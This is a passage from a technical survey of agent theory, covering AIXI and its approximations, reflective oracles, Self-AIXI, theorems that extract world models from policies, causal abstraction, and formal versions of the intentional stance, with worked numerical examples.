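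But these states never repeat, and no program can compute AIXI's policy. Hutter's method of merging histories doesn't help, because it requires the values AIXI has to compute.

Veness and colleagues made the AIXI design practical by shrinking the class of environments. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) and the longer *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) describe their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, which replaces the mixture over all programs with a mixture over prediction suffix trees. These trees predict the next bit from at most the last D bits of the history, and the prior favours small trees. The agent also replaces the full expectimax search with Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the values of actions from sampled futures.

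The context tree weighting algorithm computes the mixture without listing the trees. Each node of a single large tree stores a probability for the bits seen in its context. At a non-leaf node, this probability is half the node's own estimate plus half the product of its two children's probabilities.

Suppose D = 1 and the percept is a single bit that copies the agent's action. After the actions 0, 1, 0, 1, a tree that ignores the action assigns the percepts probability 3/128, while a tree that predicts separately for each action assigns them 9/64. Both trees use the standard estimate, which adds half a count to each outcome. They start with equal weight, so after four steps the mixture gives 6/7 of its weight to the tree that uses the action.

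After t steps, the large tree has at most on the order of tD log(|O||R|) nodes, where |O| and |R| are the numbers of possible observations and rewards. In practice this is far fewer than the 2ᴰ nodes of a full tree.

However, the class no longer contains every computable POMDP. It excludes the tiger problem, for example, where the agent's predictions depend on all the sounds since a door last opened. The agent is now Bayes-optimal only for a mixture over suffix trees, and only if its search is exact. An unlucky prior can also still be dogmatic, because a suffix tree needs to remember only one percept to represent "reward 0 forever".

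### An environment with another AIXI in it

Swapping actions and observations turns an agent into an environment, so AIXI's class of environments contains every computable agent as a possible opponent. AIXI itself isn't computable, so if two AIXIs play each other, each one's environment includes the other and lies outside its class. Adding AIXI to the class doesn't solve the problem, because the best agent for the larger class is a new agent, which may be outside that class too.

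Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. Each player should give positive probability to what the others actually do, even though all of them are optimising against their own beliefs. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who posed the problem in 1993, solved it for a small class of strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player using one of these strategies cooperates until a chosen time, or until anyone defects, and defects from then on. A player who believes the other is using such a strategy has a best response in the same class.

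Matching pennies shows why large classes are difficult. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second if they differ. If both choose deterministically and predict each other correctly, the loser should switch, so the players must be able to randomise. But a Bayesian agent has a reason to randomise only when two actions have equal value.

In 2015, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced the reflective oracle for this purpose. A program can query the oracle on whether some program T, which may itself query the oracle, outputs a given symbol with probability greater than p. The oracle returns yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If they are equal, it may return either at random. If T sometimes fails to halt, the oracle assigns the probability of not halting to some output.

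The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself outputs heads with probability above ½, then outputs tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Either definite answer would be false. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs heads with probability exactly ½, which is a case where a random answer is allowed.

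Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that for the class of environments computable with a reflective oracle, the Bayes-optimal policy is also computable with the oracle. The class therefore includes environments that contain other Bayesian agents of the same kind. To choose between actions worth 0.7 and 0.4, such an agent can write a program that outputs "first" with probability ½(1 + 0.7 − 0.4) = 0.65, and ask the oracle whether that probability is above ½. If the values are equal, the probability is ½ and the oracle's answer may be random, which is how two Bayesian players can come to randomise in matching pennies.

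The 2016 paper suggested that its oracles would also solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, but gave no proof. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues proved it in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). If the players know the repeated game but not each other's strategies, their play eventually resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain much by changing strategy. If they don't know the game either, the result requires Thompson sampling. The probability that each player's strategy is nearly a best response then tends to 1.

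Earlier impossibility theorems don't apply, because their assumptions fail for this class. One assumes that for every random strategy, the class contains a deterministic strategy that only picks actions the random one takes with at least some fixed probability. Wyeth and colleagues construct a strategy that, at step t, queries the oracle about the t-th program and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class eventually picks an action that this one never takes.

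Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answer but can't compute how close they are. AIXI may be harder to compute. But the theory also requires all players to use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. The solution also uses a new agent with a new class, so it doesn't embed two of Hutter's original AIXIs in one environment.

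### When the agent is part of the environment

AIXI also assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only through the buttons. They examine the simplest alternative, joint AIXI, whose hypotheses predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts.

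Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose it can press a green or a red button and considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, it presses green 90% of the time and both buttons give a reward of 1. Under the second, it presses green 10% of the time and neither button gives a reward. Joint AIXI values green at 0.9 and red at 0.1, although its choice has no effect on which world it is in. AIXI values both at 0.5 because its environments don't predict actions.

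Joint AIXI can also fail to learn very simple environments. If each percept copies the agent's last action, AIXI's mixture gives the correct percepts at least some fixed positive probability, however long the history. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequence of actions, the joint mixture's probability for the same percepts tends to zero. So although joint AIXI's class of hypotheses is broader in one respect, its mixture lacks AIXI's guarantee about predictions.

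No program can generate that sequence of actions, and joint AIXI might never produce it, so nobody knows how the agent would behave in practice. Rescaling the mixture so that its probabilities add up to 1 makes it learn every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. Whether this also works for random environments is an open question.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Meulemans and colleagues, develops a theory of multi-agent learning in which hypotheses describe the agent and its environment together. It notes that a bad prior can still keep AIXI from behaving optimally, and points to Thompson sampling as a remedy. Modelling the agent as part of the world is thus a separate problem from making it explore.

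### An agent that predicts itself

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya et al.) proposes an agent that replaces most of AIXI's planning with predictions of its own behaviour. Self-AIXI keeps the mixture ξ over environments and adds a mixture ζ over policies, which it updates on its own actions. It chooses the action that would have the highest value if it acted as ζ predicts from then on. Each choice is thus a one-step improvement on its predicted behaviour, and updating ζ incorporates these improvements into later predictions.

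They prove three main results about the long run.

| Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|
| By ξ's estimate, Self-AIXI's expected value approaches AIXI's | Self-AIXI's policy is in its own policy class, and is "sensible off-policy" |
| In the true environment, Self-AIXI does as well as AIXI would | The same, and ξ learns to predict what would happen under AIXI's policy |
| If some policy learns to act optimally in every environment of the class, so does Self-AIXI | ζ's value stays close to that of policies that learn to do this |

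The "sensible off-policy" condition limits how far the agent's value can fall short of the optimum after actions it doesn't take. The expected shortfall after the worst action must be less than 1/γ times the expected shortfall after the agent's own action. The first shortfall can therefore be at most about 11% larger than the second at γ = 0.9, and about 1% larger at γ = 0.99. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI satisfies this condition except in some exotic classes of environments.

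The condition can fail in a simple environment if the self-model is unfavourable. Suppose staying in a hall gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Entering a room gives no reward at first, but one of the room's two buttons gives a reward of 1 at every press, and the agent can stay there forever. With γ = 0.9, staying in the hall is worth 5 and entering is worth 9. Self-AIXI knows all this, but its self-model is a dogmatic prior that attributes any entry into the room to a policy that always presses the wrong button. It therefore values entering at 0 and never goes in, although it would press the right button if it did. The shortfall is 10 in the room and 4 in the hall, so the condition fails even though the agent's true policy is in its policy class.

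Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct policy classes that contain Self-AIXI's own policy, which the original paper had only assumed to exist. They also find an error in one of that paper's formulas, which doesn't update the self-model on the latest action. They add that nobody has yet proved the off-policy condition for any combination of policies and environments.

In experiments with context tree weighting and Monte Carlo tree search, Catt and colleagues found that an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two. This supports self-prediction as a practical method, but the comparison is too small to provide much evidence about the theorems' assumptions.

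### The claimed link to active inference

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, claim that AIXI's choices minimise free energy and that Self-AIXI seeks empowerment. Empowerment is the largest mutual information an agent can create between its actions and what happens next. It is high where the agent's choices lead to many distinguishable futures. They start from a version of Self-AIXI that maximises

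Q(h, a) − λ ln(π\*(a | h) / ζ(a | h)),

where π\* is AIXI's policy. Catt and colleagues' agent has no such extra term, so it corresponds to λ = 0. The term also requires the agent to know π\*, the policy it is supposed to approach.

The sign of the extra term is also a problem. Suppose two actions have the same Q, π\* takes them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and ζ assigns each a probability of 0.5. With λ = 1, the extra term is −0.59 for the first action and +1.61 for the second, so the agent picks the one that π\* usually avoids. A negative λ, which Hayashi and Takahashi mention at one point in their appendix, would correct this.

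The link to empowerment rests on an identity: "variational empowerment" equals mutual information minus the divergence between π\* and ζ. The paper argues that this divergence vanishes as the agent learns, so the agent maximises empowerment. But a vanishing divergence only makes variational empowerment equal to the mutual information, which may still be low. For example, a thermostat with a disconnected heater can predict its own switching perfectly and still have zero empowerment.

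The link to free energy has a similar gap. They turn Q into action probabilities with a softmax, so the most probable action is always the one with the highest Q. This is true of any agent that maximises Q, and the softmax doesn't add a drive to reduce uncertainty. Their free energy also contains no preferred distribution over outcomes, so it isn't the expected free energy that active inference agents minimise.

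A narrower translation follows from Da Costa and colleagues' theorem about sophisticated inference. If AIXI has a finite lifetime, only finitely many histories are possible, and they can serve as the states of an MDP whose transition probabilities come from ξ. Each history also records the time, so the reward can include the discount for that step. In the limit as β goes to infinity, sophisticated inference chooses actions that are optimal for AIXI. The translation keeps AIXI's prior as well as its objective, so if AIXI has a dogmatic prior, the active inference agent has the same one.

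## Does the same behaviour imply the same model inside?

A translation that keeps only an agent's choices may lose its model of the world, as the translation from the planning thermostat to the lookup table did. We could infer nothing about that thermostat's estimates from its choices, but it had only one goal. If an agent can pursue many goals in the same room, we can infer much more about its model from its choices.

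### Reading a world model out of a policy

An agent is model-based if it plans with a model of how its actions change the state, and model-free if it doesn't. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the policy of any sufficiently general agent determines an approximate model of its environment, even if the agent is model-free.

Their environment is an MDP without a reward. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state and follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as an extra input. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, each requiring a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a set of alternative sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every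 goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Suppose we want to find the probability p that the thermostat's comfortable room turns cold when the heater is off. The true value is 0.2. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give the agent a goal with two alternatives. In one, it starts by switching the heater off, and then at most k of N later tries of "off" in a comfortable room turn the room cold. In the other, it starts by switching the heater on, and more than k of the N tries turn the room cold. The first action only commits the agent to one alternative.
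2. The number X of cold results follows a binomial distribution, whatever the agent does between tries. The best chances of success are therefore P(X ≤ k) and P(X > k).
3. Raise k from 0 until the agent's first action changes from "on" to "off", and call this value k\*. For an optimal agent, k\* is the median of X, which is close to Np.
4. Estimate p as k\*/N.

With N = 10, P(X ≤ 1) is 0.38 and P(X ≤ 2) is 0.68, so an optimal agent changes at k = 2 and the estimate is 0.2. An agent with δ = 0.5 may change at k = 1, giving an estimate of 0.1, because 0.38 is more than half of 0.62.

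Each try takes two subgoals, so the depth is n = 2N + 1. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For p = 0.2 and an optimal agent, this bound is 0.13 at depth 21 and 0.04 at depth 201. For an agent that succeeds a tenth as often as an optimal one, the bound is also 0.04 at depth 2,001. Even a poor agent's behaviour therefore reveals an accurate model if the agent maintains its relative success rate on deep enough goals. The bound is weaker relative to p for rare events. If p is 0.001, the bound at depth 201 is 0.0032, more than three times p, so the agent may not need to know that the transition is possible.

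The result doesn't hold for agents that look only one step ahead. If an agent must reach every goal at the next step, it only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed. The same choices would also be optimal if all actions had equal chances, however high or low. Richens and colleagues prove that no algorithm can use such an agent's policy to put any bound on a transition probability.

### How far the extraction goes

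The experiment used a simpler version of the algorithm, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The table shows the mean error of the extracted probabilities.

| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 3,000 | 0.097 | 0.063 | 0.058 |
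| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the algorithm still worked when their average performance was good. However, these agents were model-based, meaning that each had learned transition probabilities and planned with them. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover a model already known to be there, but doesn't test whether model-free agents contain one. The agents' own errors probably explain most of the error at depth 600, since even 10,000 steps allow only about 100 tries of each action in each state.

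*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to policies that randomise, provided δ is below ½. At δ = ½, an agent can choose its first action by a coin toss, which reveals nothing about p. The theorem also holds if the agent can't see the state, even if every state looks the same. This works because the goals refer to the hidden states. After its first action, the agent can act at random until it has completed the N tries, and it may succeed without knowing it. Cifuentes notes that an agent with no useful observations wouldn't need a model if the goals referred to observations instead. A penalty for slow success might also invalidate the result.

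*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average and uses bets on the tests of predictive state representations. In the tiger problem, the chance that the next sound comes from the left is 0.745 after one sound from the left and 0.83 after two. An agent that bets at even odds makes the same bet both times, so its bets don't reveal the probability. But if the agent can choose between betting on the sound and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, the chance of winning at which it switches reveals the probability.

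### Containing a model and computing with it

These theorems give one way to translate a model-free agent into a model-based one, by extracting the transition probabilities and then planning with them. The environment with 20 states has 2,000 probabilities to estimate, and with N = 100, a binary search needs about seven goals for each. The resulting planner should be competent if the estimates are accurate, but it won't necessarily repeat the original agent's mistakes, so its behaviour may differ.

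The extraction doesn't show that the original agent computes with a model. Suppose an engineer solves every goal up to depth 21, stores the choices in a table and deletes the solver. The algorithm recovers p from the table just as it would from a planner. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. But their result does support the claim that some person or learning process had to obtain information about p to fill in the table.

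One can object that the test goals come close to asking the agent for p. Cifuentes points out that to meet them, the agent needs only the arithmetic to tell which alternative is more likely. The theorem requires the agent to be good at goals like "turn the room cold at most twice in ten tries", and an agent that is good at household tasks may not be good at these.

Still, the theorem establishes more than some older results. In 1970, Conant and Ashby claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that this "model" is only a deterministic policy, which may do the same thing in every state. Savage's representation theorem assigns beliefs to any agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, but those beliefs may be unrelated to the real environment. The extraction algorithm recovers the environment's actual probabilities if the agent is competent,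 but it recovers the agent's own mistaken model if the agent is competent only according to that model.

Nayebi also proves that a competent agent must keep some histories distinct in memory. Suppose the tiger agent has heard either "left, left" or "right, right, left". The last sound is the same, but the chance that the next one comes from the left is 0.83 in the first case and 0.26 in the second. If the agent's memory merges these histories, it has to bet the same way after both, and its success rate falls on average at least a third below the best possible. If two competent agents also make no distinctions beyond those the bets require, their memory states correspond one to one. The planning thermostat doesn't meet this last condition, because it keeps counts that it never needs for its choices.

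We can test whether an agent computes with a model by changing the model and observing the agent's behaviour. If an engineer changes a planner's stored value of p from 0.2 to 0.6, its first action changes at k = 6 instead of k = 2, and its other plans that depend on p also adjust. No single entry in the table has this effect. Richens and colleagues warn that using such consistency to prove that an agent has a world model may be circular, because behaving well under interventions may already require a causal model.

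### When observations agree and interventions differ

Suppose two factories each have a lamp and a machine. In both factories, the lamp and the machine are each on half the time, and they are in the same state 90% of the time. In the first, the machine turns on the lamp to show that it is running. In the second, the lamp is part of a circuit that starts the machine. An observer cannot tell the factories apart by watching, but can do so by forcing the lamp on, because this makes the machine more likely to run only in the second factory.

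| | Machine controls lamp | Lamp controls machine |
|---|---|---|
| Both on / both off / different | 0.45 / 0.45 / 0.10 | 0.45 / 0.45 / 0.10 |
| Chance that the machine runs, if we see the lamp on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that the machine runs, if we force the lamp on | 0.5 | 0.9 |

In Judea Pearl's notation, the last row is P(machine runs | do(lamp on)). The do-operator sets a variable from outside and cuts the influence of its usual causes. A causal Bayesian network is a graph of causes and effects, with probabilities from which we can compute the result of any such intervention.

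In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent must have learned such a network if it can adapt to a large enough set of interventions. Suppose an agent must predict whether the machine is running, without seeing the machine or the lamp. An experimenter forces the lamp on with probability q and otherwise stops the machine. The agent knows q but not which intervention took place. If the lamp controls the machine, the machine runs with probability 0.9q, so an optimal agent starts predicting "running" once q exceeds 0.56. If the machine controls the lamp, the probability is 0.5q, so "running" is never the better prediction. As with k\*, we can infer a probability from the value of q at which the agent changes its prediction.

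For optimal agents, the theorem recovers the graph and the probabilities of all variables that influence the utility. If the agents have some regret, the recovered graph may miss weak causal links, and the errors grow in proportion to the regret when it is small. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret under these interventions.

The assumptions differ from those of the 2025 theorem. The result assumes that the agent's decision can't influence the environment, so it covers prediction and diagnosis but not MDPs. It also assumes that the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities and that the agent knows which intervention or mixture of interventions applies. Even then, the result does not hold in rare cases, such as when a variable changes only the variance of the utility and never its mean.

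Together, the two theorems show that adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals. If an MDP's state includes both the lamp and the machine, an agent can plan for any goal using only the transition probabilities. But it generally can't tell from them whether the lamp controls the machine within a single time step. A translation that preserves behaviour therefore preserves causal structure only if "behaviour" includes how the agent responds to interventions.

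### Translations that commute with interventions

Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a standard for translating between causal models in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). A structural equation model computes each variable from its direct causes and a random disturbance. A translation consists of a function τ from the states of a detailed model to those of a coarser one, and a function ω from the permitted interventions on the first to interventions on the second. The translation is an exact transformation if, for every permitted intervention i, the following two procedures give the same distribution:

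- Perform i in the detailed model, then apply τ to the result.
- Perform ω(i) in the coarser model.

The map ω must also preserve order, so that if one intervention extends another by fixing more variables, its translation does too.

Suppose a dial sets two heaters to the same power, but the second heater faces an open window and has no effect on the room. The temperature rises by the power of the first heater. A coarser model that includes only the total power predicts a rise of half the total, which matches every observation. But if an engineer separately sets the first heater to 2 and the second to 0, the temperature rises by 2. If the engineer swaps the settings, it doesn't rise. The coarser model predicts a rise of 1 in both cases, so the transformation isn't exact.

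It becomes exact again if the only permitted interventions set both heaters to the same power. Beckers and Halpern object in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) that restricting interventions in this way can hide real differences between models, and that the choice of probabilities can too. For example, suppose two slot machines each have two buttons and toss a hidden fair coin. The first machine pays on heads, whichever button the player presses. The second pays on heads for the left button and on tails for the right one. Every button pays half the time, so an exact transformation can map the second machine to the first. If the coin instead lands heads 90% of the time, both buttons on the first machine pay 90% of the time, but the right button on the second pays only 10% of the time.

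Beckers and Halpern therefore introduced stricter definitions. A uniform transformation must work for every distribution of the detailed model's disturbances, which rules out the slot machines. In an abstraction, τ itself determines which interventions correspond, so the modeller can't choose ω separately. A strong abstraction also requires every intervention on the coarser model to have a counterpart in the detailed one. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) uses a different mathematical framework, in which the condition on interventions doesn't depend on the probabilities.

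The slot machines also differ in what would have happened if the player had pressed the other button. Suppose a player presses left and loses. The right button would have lost too on the first machine, but it would have won on the second. With a fair coin, no experiment that records one button press per toss can distinguish the machines. Nayebi proves that even an agent that is optimal on all the extraction goals generally doesn't reveal the answers to such counterfactual questions.

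### A gambler's own inclination

Counterfactual information can be valuable if the agent can obtain it. In a bandit problem, each action, or arm, gives a random reward and has no effect on later rounds. In 2015, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl described a bandit in which hidden factors influence both which machine a gambler is inclined to play and how much each machine pays. According to *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016), their example was a casino with drunk and sober customers. In a version with simple numbers, half the gamblers are drunk, and each machine pays less to the gamblers who are inclined to play it.

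| Gambler | Inclined to play | Left machine pays | Right machine pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | left | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Drunk | right | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Gamblers who follow their inclinations earn 0.2 per round on average. Each machine pays 0.4 on average when chosen at random, and a bandit algorithm without further information can't average more than that. A gambler who always does the opposite of what they feel like doing earns 0.6, which is 0.2 more per round than the algorithm, or 200 more over 1,000 rounds.

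The hidden factor doesn't bias the ordinary learner's estimates. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes a standard bandit as a causal model with two observed variables, the action and the reward, in which choosing an arm is an intervention. This intervention cuts the link from the hidden factor to the action. *Best Arm Identification with Unknown Post-Action Context Distribution* (2026) uses the same fact to show that its algorithm keeps its guarantees despite hidden confounding. The learner in the casino correctly estimates that each machine pays 0.4 on average, but it ignores the evidence that the gambler's inclination gives about their hidden state.

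Bareinboim and colleagues' rule picks the action with the highest expected reward given the agent's inclination. This expected reward is a counterfactual average, such as what an agent about to play the left machine would have earned on average by playing the right one. An agent can still estimate it from experience if it notices its inclination i before acting and then chooses a machine a at random. Because the random choice doesn't depend on the hidden state, the counterfactual average equals E[reward | i, a].

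If we add the inclination to the observations, the casino becomes an ordinary contextual bandit, in which the learner sees some information before each choice. There are two inclinations and two machines, so a standard algorithm only needs to estimate four average rewards. In this example, causal reinforcement learning needs an extra observation but no new kind of learner. Anyone who claims that it can do more than ordinary reinforcement learning should specify whether both receive the same observations.

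However, this translation changes the interface substantially by moving part of the agent's internal state into its observations. A history normally records what the agent did, not what it was about to do. If a gambler stays drunk for several rounds, earlier payouts also provide evidence about the hidden state, and the problem becomes a POMDP.

The agent must also be able to override the inclination. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* points out that overruling a patient or doctor is often impossible or unethical. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trade-off between autonomy and performance, because a system that ignores human input may lose useful information. In the casino, a machine that replaces the gambler without access to human inclinations can earn only 0.4 per round, while one that asks the gambler first can earn 0.6.

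Causal reasoning can still save the agent some learning. Suppose the casino has records of ordinary play, in which people who chose the right machine earned 0.2 on average. In a separate experiment that assigned machines at random and didn't record inclinations, the right machine paid 0.4. Let z be what it would pay people inclined to play left. Since half the gamblers have each inclination,

0.4 = ½ × 0.2 + ½ × z,

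so z = 0.6. The same calculation works for the left machine. An agent with both sets of data therefore knows, before its first round, that it should do the opposite of what it is inclined to do. A contextual bandit algorithm that starts without these data has to discover this by trying both machines.

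## When can an arbitrary system be described as an agent of a given kind?

Richens and colleagues could extract a world model from a policy because they assumed a competent agent. We can't start from that assumption with a lock or a chemical reaction. Each has states that change in response to inputs, and to translate it into an agent formalism, we have to decide which beliefs and goals those states represent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of describing a system the intentional stance. We treat the system as a rational agent and predict that it will do whatever serves its goals, given its beliefs, instead of working through its physics. A formal version of this stance needs conditions that some systems fail, because a description that fits every system is uninformative.

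### Reading beliefs into a machine

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) starts from a machine with a set of states y, a set of inputs s, and fixed probabilities of moving to each next state y′. To interpret the machine, we imagine an outside world with hidden states h. A model κ(h′, s | h) gives the probability that this world moves from h to h′ and sends the machine the input s. An interpretation map ψ assigns each machine state y a belief about the hidden state, in which h has probability ψ(h | y).

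Together, the belief and the model predict what happens next. Let P(h′, s | y) be the sum of κ(h′, s | h) ψ(h | y) over all h, and let P(s | y) be the resulting total probability of input s. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever the machine can move from y to y′ on input s,

P(h′, s | y) = P(s | y) ψ(h′ | y′).

If P(s | y) is nonzero, dividing both sides by it gives Bayes' rule, so the belief assigned to the new state must be the posterior. If P(s | y) is zero, both sides are zero and the equation allows any new belief. For a deterministic machine, the equation is another commuting square, since updating the machine and then reading off its belief gives the same result as reading off the belief and then updating it.

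Suppose a machine detects sounds from a tiger behind one of two doors but stores only the last sound. It has three states, "none", "left" and "right", and each sound moves it to the state of the same name. The table shows four ways to interpret the machine.

| Attributed model of the world | Belief that the tiger is on the left in "none" / "left" / "right" | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| The tiger stays put and sounds are always right | 0.5 / 1 / 0 | Yes |
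| The tiger stays put and sounds are right 85% of the time | 0.5 / 0.85 and 0.97 / 0.15 and 0.03 | No |
| The tiger picks a random door before each sound, and sounds are right 85% of the time | 0.5 / 0.85 / 0.15 | Yes |
| Sounds have nothing to do with the tiger | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0.5 | Yes |

If the tiger stays put and sounds are right 85% of the time, one sound from the left should produce a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, and a second should raise it to 0.97. The machine is in the state "left" after both sounds, so no single belief matches that state. If the tiger moves to a random side before each sound, earlier sounds are irrelevant, and the machine loses no useful information by storing only the latest one.

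The interpretation with perfect hearing is consistent because of the exception for impossible inputs. It assigns zero probability to a sound from the right when the machine is in the state "left", so the equation doesn't restrict what the machine does if it hears one. Virgo and colleagues use the same exception in their own three-state example, where the machine may jump at random after an input ruled out by the belief attributed to it.

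Consistency depends only on the machine, not on where the tiger is, so the attributed beliefs can be consistent but false. The free energy principle, the physical theory associated with active inference, also maps internal states to beliefs, but according to Virgo and colleagues it appears to derive the model from the actual dynamics of the system and its surroundings.

A machine with more memory can also have several interpretations. Suppose a machine counts heads and tails, starting both counts at 1. Its dynamics fit two interpretations equally well. We can read the counts as a belief about the unknown bias of a single coin, or we can assume that the coin lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time and read the difference between the counts as a belief about which of the two is true. After three heads and one tail, the machine under the first interpretation predicts heads on the next toss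 with probability 0.67. Under the second, it is 90% sure that the coin favours heads, and predicts heads with probability 0.70.

The two-coin interpretation comes from a simpler machine that stores only the difference between the two counts. The function that subtracts one count from the other makes the square for matching internal states commute, so the simpler machine's interpretation also gives one for the counting machine. A translation from one machine to another therefore turns interpretations of the target into interpretations of the source.

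With finitely many states, consistency depends on which transitions are possible, not how likely they are, which makes the definition fragile. Suppose that after each sound the tiger machine has a one-in-a-million chance of ending up in either of the wrong states. Any sound can then lead to any state, so all three states must have the same posterior, and only constant beliefs are consistent. Exact bisimulation of MDPs had the same weakness, which bisimulation metrics fixed. Virgo and colleagues expect similar equations to exist for approximate Bayesian updating but do not give them.

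### Adding actions and goals

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extend the definition to machines that act. The machine's output is now a function of its state, and the model κ(h′, s | h, a) lets the action a influence the imagined world. The interpretation also includes a reward r(h, a) and a discount factor, which makes the imagined world a POMDP. The machine counts as solving this POMDP if it meets two conditions:

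- The beliefs assigned to its states update by Bayes' rule, given its actions and inputs.
- In every state, its output is the optimal action for the belief assigned to that state.

The reward exists only in the interpretation, so the machine never receives it. To show that such machines exist, Biehl and Virgo build one from the known solution of a POMDP with two hidden states. Its internal state is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted directly as a probability.

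The tiger controller with five memory states also qualifies, because each sound moves it to the state with the correct posterior and it opens a door exactly when the optimal policy does.

We can also describe this controller as solving a different problem. Suppose sounds are right only 65% of the time. The states for a lead of two on either side then correspond to beliefs of 0.22 and 0.78, and the beliefs still update correctly. With the original penalty of 100 for meeting the tiger, opening a door at 0.78 would be a mistake, so the second condition fails. But if the penalty is only 18 and the discount factor is close to 1, it is again best to open a door at a lead of two. The controller is therefore optimal both for the original problem and for one with less accurate sounds and a smaller penalty.

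The definition still excludes some machines. If every input can lead from any state to any other, all states carry the same belief, so a machine whose output varies can't be optimal for any POMDP under this definition. A thermostat with slightly unreliable memory would be excluded for this reason, although most people would find it easier to describe a thermostat as an agent than to describe a lock as one.

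### Describing behaviour alone

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) interpret only what a system does, not its internal states. The proofs are in their *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). Their basic object is a transducer, which gives a probability for each possible output and, after each output and input, turns into another transducer. A transducer is close to a policy, but it doesn't specify what the system would do after outputs it never produces.

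Coinduction makes the definition rigorous, although it seems circular because it explains transducers in terms of transducers. Ordinary induction builds finite objects up from a starting case. A process that runs forever has no final step to build from, so a coinductive definition specifies what we can observe now and what is left afterwards. To prove two transducers equal, we match them one step at a time, as in bisimulation. McGregor and colleagues point out that they could have proved their results without coinduction, but it fits the step-by-step way these systems run.

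A teleo-environment represents a system's beliefs and goals together. It is a transducer that receives the system's actions and returns observations, along with a success signal that the system can't see. A policy is optimal if it maximises the probability of at least one success. If a system's policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, we may describe the system as believing it is in that environment and wanting success. This definition doesn't depend on the system's actual environment.

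The attributed beliefs don't change by ordinary Bayesian updating as the system acts. Suppose the first step succeeds with probability 0.9 and leads to situation X, and otherwise leads to situation Y. The system can't tell X from Y. In X, only action A brings another success, and in Y, only action B brings a first one. Ordinary Bayesian updating assigns X a probability of 0.9, which favors A. But a second success is worth nothing, so A leaves the chance of at least one success at 0.9, while B raises it to 1.

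An optimal system therefore acts as if it had learned that it hasn't succeeded yet, even though it has no such information. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering. They prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after any exchange the rest of the policy is optimal for the environment updated in this way. The same behaviour can also be described with ordinary updating, if the attributed environment is changed so that success can happen only once.

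These results can fail for systems with limited memory. In a version of the absent-minded driver problem, a driver has to turn off at the second of many identical exits but can't remember passing the first. A memoryless driver who turns off with probability p at every exit succeeds with probability p(1 − p), so p = ½ is optimal. After the driver passes the first exit, the updated problem is to turn off at the next exit, and p = ½ is no longer optimal because a memoryless driver who nearly always turns off would do better.

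### The triviality objection

Some goals fit any behaviour. Under a constant reward, all policies are equally good, so every system is optimal. In McGregor and colleagues' framework, every system is also optimal in an environment where success never happens.

Requiring the policy to be uniquely optimal excludes constant rewards, but McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy also meets this requirement. They construct an environment that gives the system a ¾ chance of success at every step as long as it follows the policy, and no further chance once it departs. A system that always follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually. Any departure leaves some chance of failure, which is 1/64 if the system departs at its third action. Policies that randomise can't be uniquely optimal, because their chance of success is an average over deterministic policies, and at least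 one of those does at least as well as the average.

So unique optimality excludes only systems that behave randomly. A lock, for example, meets this criterion if we say that its goal is to behave exactly like a lock. McGregor and colleagues describe this as a kind of no-go theorem against recognising agents by some special feature of their behaviour. They concede that attributing such goals would rarely help explain a real agent, but their framework cannot rank one attribution above another.

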